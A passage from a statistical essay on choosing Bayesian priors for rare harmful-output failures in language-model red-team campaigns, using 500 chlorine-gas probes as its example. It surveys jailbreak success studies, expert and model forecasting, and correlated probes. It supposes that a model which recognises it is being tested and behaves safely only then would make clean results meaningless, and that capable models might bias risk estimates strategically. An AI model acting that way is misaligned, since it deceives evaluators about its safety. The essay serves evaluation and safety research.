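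The expert also supplied only two numbers, not 500. Bockting and Bürkner warn users of their software that elicited answers typically fit more than one prior equally well. They advise running the search several times from different starting points, reviewing the resulting priors with the expert, and asking more questions if some look implausible. This wouldn't reveal the problem here, because only one beta distribution matches her two answers. Every run within the beta family would end at Beta(0.2, 100), and the analyst would see no disagreement between runs.

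### Three priors that fit the same answers

Suppose the statistician moves some of a prior's weight from a rate of exactly zero to a small rate *e*. At a rate of zero, all *n* probes pass. At a rate of *e*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, which is never more than *n* × *e*. The move therefore can't change the probability of any result by more than *n* × *e* times the weight moved.

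With 500 probes, the limit is five percentage points for a rate of 1 in 10,000, half a point for 1 in 100,000, and a twentieth of a point for 1 in a million. An expert who can't say whether her own probability is 60% or 80% can't estimate it to within half a point.

Here are three priors that all fit her answers:

- The *beta prior* is Beta(0.2, 100).
- The *zero-lump prior* has 69% of its weight at exactly zero and 31% at 0.0064, or about 1 in 156.
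- The *tiny-rate prior* has 69% at 1 in 100,000 and 31% at 0.0064.

This example assumes that real uses fail at the same rate as probes. The chance that a million uses pass without a failure is then 69% under the zero-lump prior, because a model with a rate of 0.0064 has no realistic chance of getting through that many. Under the tiny-rate prior it is 0.69 × 0.99999^1,000,000, or about 0.003%. Under the beta prior, the beta-binomial formula gives 15.8%.

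| Prior | Clean run of 500 probes | Average failures in 500 | Weight at or below 1 in a million | A million clean uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 69.8% | 1.00 | 17% | 16% |
| Zero-lump | 70.3% | 0.99 | 69% | 69% |
| Tiny-rate | 69.9% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.003% |

The probabilities of a clean run under the zero-lump and tiny-rate priors differ by about a third of a percentage point. Detecting a gap that small from the expert's track record would take about 18,000 campaigns, the number at which the standard error of the observed share of clean runs falls to the size of the gap.

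Running the campaign doesn't resolve the disagreement between the priors either. After 500 clean probes, the chance of a million clean uses is 23% under the beta prior, 98% under the zero-lump prior and still under 0.01% under the tiny-rate prior. The 95% upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.17%, zero and 0.001%, respectively. The posterior means are closer together, at about 1 in 3,000, 1 in 8,800 and 1 in 8,000, so the choice of prior matters less for a decision that depends only on the expected number of failures. The claim "there is a 95% chance that fewer than one in a million uses will fail" is true only under the zero-lump prior.

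### How much the beta formula adds

The beta prior puts 17% of its weight on rates below one in a million, but nothing the expert said implies that figure. Priors that match her two answers can put anywhere from 0% to about 69% of their weight there.

More answers from her would help the statistician choose between priors, but they wouldn't settle the chance of a million clean uses. The beta prior gives a 12% chance of exactly one failure in 500 probes, while the two lumpy priors give about 4%, so one more answer could have distinguished the beta prior from the other two. But suppose she confirms every probability the beta prior implies, from no failures up to 500. About 27% of that prior's weight lies below 1 in 100,000. If the statistician moves all of that weight to zero and leaves the rest of the curve alone, none of her predictions changes by more than 0.14 percentage points, yet the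 chance of a million clean uses rises from 16% to 27%. If he moves it to 1 in 100,000 instead, that chance falls to almost nothing.

The 17% comes from the shape of the curve. Near zero, the weight that a beta prior puts below a rate *x* is proportional to *x*^*a*. With *a* = 0.2, each tenfold drop in *x* keeps 63% of the weight, so 27% lies below 1 in 100,000, 17% below 1 in a million, and 4% below 1 in a billion. The statistician calculated *a* from the expert's beliefs about campaigns that find no failures or a handful, and the weight on rates thousands of times lower comes from extending the formula.

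Some evidence supports this kind of extension. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who repeat a harmful request until the model complies. They modelled how the success rate per attempt varies across requests as a beta distribution. They proved that for large *N*, the share of requests that still have not succeeded after *N* attempts shrinks in proportion to *N*^(−*a*), where *a* is the distribution's first shape parameter, so risk at large budgets depends on the distribution's left tail. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

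That is a good result, but it extends real counts from many requests by a factor of ten, whereas the chlorine gas example extends two guesses by a factor of 2,000. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted parameters are specific to the chosen requests, attack and judge, and may change when those do. With *a* = 0.2, the chance of a clean run keeps halving with every 32-fold increase in the number of uses. If the prior instead puts 69% probability on a rate of exactly zero, that chance never falls below 69%. A campaign of 500 probes is too short to show which pattern holds.

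### The argument over priors when nothing has failed

Statisticians disagree about which prior to use when a study finds no events, and this matters for whether a developer could use a standard prior instead of consulting experts.

Some statisticians defend the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform and one due to Zellner reproduce the rule of three. They object to priors with parameters below 1 because these concentrate weight near zero, so a result with no failures merely confirms what the prior already favoured. Kerman (2011) reports in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) demonstrated this by example in *A Comparison of BayesLaplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*.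 Tuyl (2017) made the same case for results with more than two categories in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*.

The 2009 paper also corrects a common misuse of the rule. After 500 clean probes, three is an upper limit for the *expected* number of failures in the next 500, but people often read it as a limit for the actual number. Under the uniform prior, the chance of three or fewer failures is about 94%, so the limit for the count should be four.

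The uniform prior is also close to current practice in AI evaluation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals with this prior, or a standard non-Bayesian alternative, for small test sets. Its simulations draw each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so only one simulated model in 100 has an error rate below 1%. This is reasonable for benchmark scores, but it hardly tests the method on rare failures.

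Kerman prefers Beta(1/3, 1/3), which he calls neutral, because the uniform prior pulls estimates upwards when events are rare. If one probe in a large campaign fails, the uniform prior leaves about 74% of the posterior weight above the observed rate, and the neutral prior leaves very nearly half. This advantage disappears when the count is zero, because no weight can lie below an observed rate of zero. Kerman accepts that the data then provide no evidence that the rate differs from zero, so all such evidence has to come from the prior, and he writes that confident statements need an informative prior.

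Winkler and colleagues think analysts should be candid about what they know instead of picking a default that looks cautious, partly because of one family's experience. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. That supposedly conservative figure put the chance that she really had the disorder below 2%, compared with 5.3% under a prior based on what was known about the test. The high false-positive rate had made a real illness look less likely. A red-team analyst could make the same mistake with a judge that sometimes raises false alarms, since assuming a "cautiously" high false-alarm rate makes a real failure easier to dismiss.

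The table applies each position to a clean run of 500 chlorine gas probes, using the expert's beta prior as the informative prior. It also includes the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common default.

| Prior | Chance of the clean run, before testing | Mean rate afterwards | 95% upper limit afterwards | Chance that the next million are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.2% | 1 in 502 | 0.60% | 0.05% |
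| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 2.5% | 1 in 1,002 | 0.38% | 2.2% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 6.4% | 1 in 1,502 | 0.29% | 8% |
| Expert's, Beta(0.2, 100) | 70% | 1 in 3,000 | 0.17% | 23% |

The column for the clean run is the best argument for asking experts. The uniform prior puts the odds against a clean run at 500 to 1, and no one who has worked with a well-trained model would bet against a clean run at those odds. Kerman defends default priors as technical devices whose predictions before the data arrive needn't interest anyone. That may be acceptable when plenty of data will follow, but after a clean run the choice of prior still changes the upper limit by a factor of more than three and the final column by a factor of more than 400.

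The final column also illustrates an old objection to the uniform prior. After *n* clean cases, this prior gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) that all *N* members of a population are clean, which is near one only if you have examined most of the population. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that this contradicts scientific practice, since people firmly believe all ravens are black after seeing only a tiny fraction of them.

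J. B. S. Haldane and Harold Jeffreys responded by assigning some prior probability specifically to the extreme rates, 0 and 1. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) analyses a version that puts a quarter of the probability on each extreme and spreads the rest evenly over the rates in between. After *n* clean tests, the chance that no failure will ever occur is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 3). *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives the strength of the evidence in this setup as a factor of (*n* + 1)/2 in favour of a universal law, which here means that the model never fails. After 500 clean probes, the factor is 250.5 and the chance that the model never fails is 99.6%.

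With the same 500 probes, the chance of a clean million is therefore 0.05% under the uniform prior and at least 99.6% once the lumps are added. Tuyl (2016), who defends the uniform prior, proposed in a seminar talk, *On the multinomial, priors and zero counts*, making similar room for parameters that are practically zero when many of the counts are zero. Whether anyone can reasonably believe that a language model's failure rate is exactly zero is a separate question.

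Even an informative prior can leave a rare rate uncertain, because more than one prior can fit the same judgements. Winkler and colleagues fitted their prior for the contrast agent to a mean and a 95% point. Kerman did the same for a trial with 2 adverse events among 1,400 patients and found that two beta priors fitted, Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4). The chance of a million cases without an adverse event is about 64% under the first and 14% under the second. A second prior, roughly Beta(0.224, 149), also fits the contrast-agent judgements. After updating on the 167 patients without a reaction, its upper 95% point is about 0.35%, three times the 0.11% that Winkler and colleagues reported.

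Experts' predictions are useful for ruling out priors. For example, a predicted 70% chance of a clean run is enough to reject all three defaults in the table. But the predictions can't distinguish between the priors that remain, which include the beta, zero-lump and tiny-rate priors. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests asking the expert only whether certain borderline priors are plausible. A developer could ask the same question about the beta, zero-lump and tiny-rate priors, but the expert would then have to judge the hidden rate directly, which predictive elicitation was supposed to avoid. The developer could instead keep all the priors that fit the predictions and reason with the whole set.

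### Asking about larger imaginary campaigns

If 500 probes are too few to separate these priors, the expert could be asked to imagine more. Nothing in the method requires the developer to run the campaign she is asked about. These are the chances of a clean run that each prior implies:

| Imagined probes | Beta | Zero-lump | Tiny-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 69% | 62% |
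| 100,000 | 25% | 69% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 69% | 0.003% |

Asking experts how likely a clean run is at different campaign sizes helps test the priors. At 10,000 probes, the beta prior's prediction already differs clearly from the other two, so even a rough answer would be evidence for or against it. The questions also expose contradictions, since a clean run can't become more likely as the campaign grows. If an expert gives a clean run a 70% chance at 500 probes and a 40% chance at 10,000, those answers support a prior that tapers off gradually.

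But each answer only tells us about rates down to about one over the number of probes. If she says 25% for 100,000 probes, that rules out the zero-lump prior, but the beta and tiny-rate priors both still fit, even though they give chances of 16% and almost zero for a million probes. Learning about rates near one in a million requires asking her about millions of probes.

A million probes have a 90% chance of producing no failures if the failure rate is 1 in 10 million, but almost no chance if it is 1 in 100,000. Her probability that a million probes will produce no failures is therefore roughly her probability that the rate is below one in a million. She is still estimating the hidden rate, and she has no experience of million-probe campaigns to draw on.

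No one is likely to check her answer, either. Kaur uses 100,000 roughly independent trials as an illustrative upper limit on what a benchmark could feasibly run. Even with that many trials, seeing no failures would halve the odds of a given failure rate, relative to a rate half as high, only if the given rate were above about 1.4 in 100,000. Automated probing could allow more trials, but a judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would report about 100 false failures in a million probes, so the count would mostly reflect the judge's errors.

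Bayes himself may have had a stricter view of what such probabilities mean. The encyclopaedia article *Thomas Bayes* reports that the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler reads Bayes as defining probability through bets, which can be settled only by an observable event. On that reading, a claim about an unknown rate makes sense only as far as someone can bet on its observable consequences. A bet on 500 probes can be settled when the campaign ends, but a bet on a million probes that nobody will run cannot.

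Real use eventually supplies the millions of requests missing from red-teaming, and a popular model may receive that many within a day. But those requests come from ordinary users rather than red teamers, and the developer sees the results only after deciding to release the model.

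## How well experts predict test results

The beta, zero-lump and tiny-rate priors all fit the expert's answers, but they are useless if those answers are wrong. The first premise is that experts predict probe results well. A developer can test this by comparing experts' predictions with the final counts from campaigns, but nobody can test beliefs about the hidden rate this way.

### Scoring a prediction

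A clean run neither confirms nor refutes a 70% forecast, so the comparison needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast of a clean run gets a penalty of 0.3² = 0.09 if the run is clean and 0.7² = 0.49 if it isn't.

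A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating what she believes. Suppose the penalty is the squared error and she believes 70%. If she says 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% or 50%, it is 0.25. The rule would be improper if the error were not squared, because she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best by pretending to be certain.

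The logarithmic score, which is also proper, can use her whole predictive distribution. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to the count that occurred. Beta(0.2, 100) gives a 70% chance of no failures and a 1.7% chance of exactly five, so her penalty would be 0.36 for no failures and 4.1 for five. Someone certain that the rate is 1 in 500 would get 1.0 and 5.8. He would do better than her if the campaign found exactly one failure, with a penalty of 1.0 against her 2.1.

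One campaign is a poor test of a forecaster. Suppose 70% of campaigns are clean, and one forecaster always gives a 70% chance of a clean run while her rival always says 90%. After each clean run, he gets a Brier score of 0.01 and she gets 0.09. Lower is better, so he scores better in 70% of campaigns even though his forecast is less accurate. His average score is worse by 0.04, but it takes about 84 campaigns for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A developer is unlikely to run that many comparable campaigns on one model.

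The developer also has to define what counts as a failure before the expert answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured attacks that put harmful requests into languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged the answers against written instructions. A forecast of 3% would have been close to the second result but far below the first.

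When real failures are rare, even a reasonable judge can report more false failures than real ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automated judge against 600 attack attempts labelled by hand. The judge missed 23.6% of the true failures and, for one of the tested models, wrongly flagged 4.6% of the harmless answers. At that rate, 500 harmless answers would produce 23 false failures in a campaign where the expert expected one real failure. People can recheck every flagged answer with fairly little work, but to find the missed failures they would have to read all the unflagged answers too.

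### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The closest thing to a test of the premise comes from biology. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models from mid-2025. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

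The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they came in. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a track record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
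| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated both results, and the overall median forecast for the language-model group was about five times too high.

Bad luck in the trial can't explain this. The percentages come from small numbers, five successes among 76 people and four among 77. But if each novice with a language model had had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been 0.4%.

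The ranking of the groups is much less certain. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else on the language-model group, the p-value was 0.065. When they compared superforecasters with the other experts, it was 0.24. The order of the three groups held in more than 75% of their resampled datasets. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may help more than knowledge of the subject, but they don't draw a firm conclusion from one noisy result. The result still gives a developer who planned to ask only chemists about chlorine gas a reason to include some forecasters.

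The superforecasters' predictions were close for novices who had only the internet. They were wrong mainly about how much the language models would help, which was the new part of the question. A red-team forecast about an unreleased model also has to predict the effect of something new.

Experts don't always err in the same direction, so dividing their forecasts by a fixed number, such as five, won't reliably correct them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey that asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters when language models would match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The median answer was after 2030, but when the researchers then ran the test, they found that models had already matched such a team.

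Epoch AI reports similarly mixed results from a survey in which 421 people, most of them fairly junior in AI, forecast developments in 2025. Their median forecast was almost exact for the best score on a hard mathematics benchmark (40%, against an actual 40.7%), but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Their median probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk level was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier penalty for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill, but these results give little reason for confidence in it.

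According to Epoch AI, this is because the forecasters had good trend data for benchmarks and much less for real-world effects. Red teamers predicting rare failures may have almost no data to extrapolate from, since most earlier campaigns of the same size would have found nothing.

### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well researchers could predict which of two research ideas had worked better, a task close to predicting the better of two attacks. They used 45 pairs of ideas from published papers in natural language processing. For each pair, five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged which idea had scored higher on a set of benchmarks, each spending about nine minutes.

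The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as random guessing. With only 45 pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Counting only the best researcher's predictions on each topic raised accuracy to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so that figure overstates their accuracy. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results reached 64.4%.

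The pairs came from published papers, so they included few hopeless ideas, and choosing between two ideas isn't the same as predicting a count. Still, the result suggests that people who work in a field are worse at predicting its experimental results than they might think.

Newer language models do better on a related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how much a proposed change would improve or worsen a machine-learning system's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the proposed changes. But all five models underestimated large changes in score. This matters here because a fitted prior depends on the size of the expected count.

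### How AI risk studies question experts

Most expert elicitation about AI risk asks about quantities that nobody will observe. A common method is the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert studies the material and makes private estimates. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

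In the full version, the expert gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the first two. For the 500 chlorine gas probes, an expert with a Beta(0.2, 100) prior could answer zero, five, zero and 95%.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the protocol in a two-hour workshop. They told experts the hardest Cybench task that an imaginary language model could solve, and asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the model's help. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without a model. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them after learning that they had misread the question about malware.

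The experts worked in two groups, and each settled on its own argument. One group thought that a model able to solve hard tasks would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that competition puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware. The first group gave higher probabilities throughout. An expert's final answer may therefore have depended partly on which discussion she joined, and no outcome was available to show which group was more accurate.

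Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used the protocol on a larger scale in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. Each had up to 50 sets of estimates to make for a single ransomware scenario, covering the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success at each step and the damage.

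The researchers had no outcomes to score the estimates against, so they checked whether experts far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who knew they were outliers perhaps should. The correlation for each expert ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The researchers acknowledge that this only measures consistency with the group, and that all nine experts might be far from the truth. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline figure on the sheet and gave an estimate three times lower. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

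The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this could simply be because a probability can't exceed one. If the same holds for red teaming, a developer should expect experts to agree more on the chance of a clean run than on the average number of failures. The beta prior in the running example needs both estimates.

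### Language models as the experts

Panels of human experts are slow and expensive, so several groups have tried language models instead. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, built panels in which one model answers as five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the answers, and the panelists can then revise them.

Unlike the human studies, Lorenz and Fritz's study tested predictions against known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of language models to predict it from the other agents' results. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. Most of the accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks,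 so the panels were drawing on what they knew about the systems.

An average error of five points is good when rates range from 0% to 100%, but too large to be useful for rare failures. If the true rate is 0.2%, a forecast of 5% is off by less than five points but is 25 times too high. Two of the three benchmarks have only 40 tasks each, so the lowest nonzero success rate an agent can get on them is 2.5%.

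The panels were also overconfident. Their ranges of plausible values contained the true value between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals. A prior with its spread taken from these ranges would therefore be too narrow.

For quantities without known answers, the researchers compared the panels' estimates with those of human experts. The panels and the experts agreed on most probabilities but diverged on counts. Even where they agreed, both could be wrong.

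*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to using language models as experts, based on a workshop with 22 experts. The models share their design with the systems being assessed, so their estimates are partly circular. More capable models might also bias their answers strategically. A developer who asked a chatbot to predict its own chlorine gas failures would have both problems.

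### Predicting attack success from capability

A developer can also predict results by fitting a curve to past attacks instead of relying on judgement. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks using more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair attacking the other. They found that an attack's success depends largely on the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

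They convert scores and success rates to log-odds, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and fit a straight line:

logit(success rate) = *k* × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + *b*.

The typical line has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. If the attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. If the attacker scores 62% and the target 85%, the gap is −1.25 and the predicted rate falls to 5%.

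The curve fitted to one family of models also predicted results for newer commercial models that the researchers had left out of the fit. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores implied, probably because of heavier safety training. The method needs no experts and gives the same answer each time, so it is a useful check when a panel predicts something very different.

But the study by Panfilov and colleagues can't supply a rare rate either. It tested 50 harmful requests and counted each as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, so the smallest rate above zero it could measure was 2%. At a gap of −3.5, the typical line predicts a rate below this minimum, about 0.1%. For wider gaps, the study reports only that success rates did not exceed 20%.

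### What a fivefold error does to the prior

All this evidence concerns rates of several percent or more, or questions that aren't about rates. No published study appears to have asked people to predict red-team counts, or any rare failure rate, before the test and then scored their predictions. Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures for up to a thousand times more queries than they tested, but they extrapolated from measured probabilities. OpenAI registered forecasts and a scoring rule in advance for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), but those forecasts came from simulated use.

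The fivefold miss in the laboratory trial is therefore only a guide to how wrong experts might be about chlorine gas. Suppose the expert should have expected one failure in 500 probes, but says five. The effect on the prior depends on what else she says:

| Her other answer | Fitted prior | Chance of a clean run | Mean rate after a clean run | Chance that the next million probes are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
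| No error: expects one failure | Beta(0.2, 100) | 70% | 1 in 3,000 | 23% |
| Still gives a clean run 70% | Beta(0.086, 8.5) | 70% | 1 in 5,900 | 52% |
| Keeps the same shape, *a* = 0.2 | Beta(0.2, 19.8) | 52% | 1 in 2,600 | 22% |
| Still rates her knowledge at 100 probes | Beta(1, 99) | 17% | 1 in 600 | 0.06% |

The same mistake can multiply the final estimate by five, hardly change it, or halve it. In the second row, the expert ends up more reassured even though she expected more failures. If she expects five failures on average but still gives a clean run a 70% chance, she must think a bad model would fail about 17 times in 500 probes. A clean run then rules out the bad model almost completely.

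Underestimates are more dangerous. If she predicts 0.2 failures when she should have predicted one, and still rates her knowledge as worth 100 probes, the prior is Beta(0.04, 100) and the mean failure rate after a clean run is 1 in 15,000. The mistake could be caught by checking the 70% chance she gave a clean run, because an average of 0.2 failures requires a chance of at least 82%.

The campaign corrects these errors if the model fails often enough. After five failures in 500 probes, the four priors in the table give mean failure rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 115. After a run with no failures, which is the case the developer wanted the expert's help with, her error stays in the estimate.

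### Experts who make the same mistake

Asking more experts helps if their errors differ. Suppose each expert's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two experts have correlation *ρ*. The average of *m* answers then has variance

*σ*² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] / *m*.

If each expert's prediction error has variance *σ*² and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of nine experts' predictions has an error variance of *σ*²/9. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.56*σ*², about the same as with 1.8 independent experts. At that correlation, the variance stays above *σ*²/2, the value for two independent experts, however many more experts the developer recruits.

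None of these studies estimates *ρ*, but some of their results suggest that it isn't small. The median of the 77 laboratory forecasts was still five times too high, although taking a median over that many people should remove most individual quirks. In the study of research ideas, each expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. The difference is modest, though probably too large to be chance, and whatever tendency the experts shared didn't lead them to the right answers.

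Language-model panels have a worse version of the problem. When Lorenz and Fritz asked two panels about ransom payments, four of the five panelists in each initially misread the question in the same way. Different personas on one model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A developer who wants a second opinion is therefore better off using a different model than giving the same model a different persona.

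Red teamers at one company have probably read the same reports and worked on the same earlier models, so their forecasts are unlikely to be independent. Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the trial's results and one another's answers, then asked them about a repeat of the trial in 2026. The median forecast for the language-model group was 7%, and half the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. Much of that agreement presumably came from seeing the results of the same trial, in which only nine people succeeded. Treating the forecasts as independent evidence would count those nine people dozens of times.

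One precaution is to keep the experts' answers separate. In their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues drew each simulated result from a single expert's estimates, so disagreement between experts widened the final distribution. This precaution does not protect against an error that all nine experts share, because they would agree on that point.

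## What breaks when probes are not independent

In the chlorine gas example, the statistician used the third premise, that probes are independent given the failure rate, to turn the expert's 70% chance of a clean run into Beta(0.2, 100), and again to update that prior with 500 clean results. Red-team probes often violate this premise because people write them in batches, learn from them as they go, and send them all to the same model under the same conditions.

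### Three sources of dependence

The most common source of dependence between probes is the attack family. A red teamer who disguises a request as a scene in a novel will write 25 versions of it, and if one version works, the others are more likely to work too. The versions within a family are exchangeable, and so are whole families. But the 500 probes together are not exchangeable for anyone who knows which probe belongs to which family, because two probes from the same family are much more likely to both produce failures than two probes from different families.

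Adaptive red teaming is worse, because a red teamer who gets a half-useful answer from probe 40 builds probe 41 on it. Failures then tend to come late and in runs. The order of the results matters, which means the probes aren't exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem no longer applies. There may be no fixed failure rate to put a prior on, since the chance that probe 400 produces a failure depends on what the red teamer learned from the first 399.

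The third source of dependence is a common cause that affects every probe at once. The model might recognise that it is in a test and refuse everything, or an automated judge might miss the same kind of dangerous answer every time. Order doesn't matter, so the probes remain exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem still holds, but the rate in the theorem is the failure rate with that common cause in effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model recognises the campaign and never fails in it, and that otherwise it fails once in 250 probes. A run of 500 probes then has a 57% chance of showing no failures, and a run of 100,000 still has a 50% chance. Kaur argues more generally that if the model adopts a single policy when it infers that it is under test, all the results depend on that policy, and no number of probes can provide more evidence about the model's safety than the policy itself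 would.

### What a correlated probe is worth

The *intraclass correlation*, *r*, measures how strongly results in one family move together. If each family has its own failure rate, and the average rate is *p*, then

*r* = (variance of the family rates) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

When *r* is 0, every family has the same rate and the probes are independent given that rate. When *r* is 1, all versions in a family succeed or fail together, so 25 versions give no more information than one.

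The variance of the number of failures in a family of *m* probes is the sum of *m* variances, each *p*(1 − *p*), and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The total is *m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, which survey statisticians have long used for interviews with several members of one household. Dividing the number of probes by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*.

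Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of probes. With 10 variants per family and *r* = 0.1, Kaur gets a design effect of 1.9. With 25 variants it is 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal count, so 500 chlorine gas probes are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. Adding more variants to each family doesn't help much. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that a correlated group is never equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent draws, which is 10 per family at *r* = 0.1. At that correlation, 25 variants are equivalent to 7.4 independent probes, and 1,000 variants to 9.9.

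### Which unit to count

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a precisely defined probability, and the definition includes what counts as one trial. Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 to show how easily that detail gets lost. Anthropic tested 328 held-out prompts and found four that produced a response scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses, so nobody outside the company can work out the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

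Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the statistics in their own favour by counting adaptive probes as separate trials.

One trial can still be strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. If the campaign would also break 85% of acceptable models, a clean result lowers the odds by only a third. Developers could measure the 90% figure by running the same procedure on a model they know to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that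 almost none report such a figure.

If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the expert's 70% forecast sets the average chance that a campaign finds something at 30%, but not how sure she is of that figure. Beta(0.3, 0.7) and Beta(30, 70) priors over that chance both match her forecast, and neither depends on the campaign having 500 probes. One clean campaign would cut the average to 15% under the first prior and hardly move it under the second.

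### Two beliefs behind one prediction

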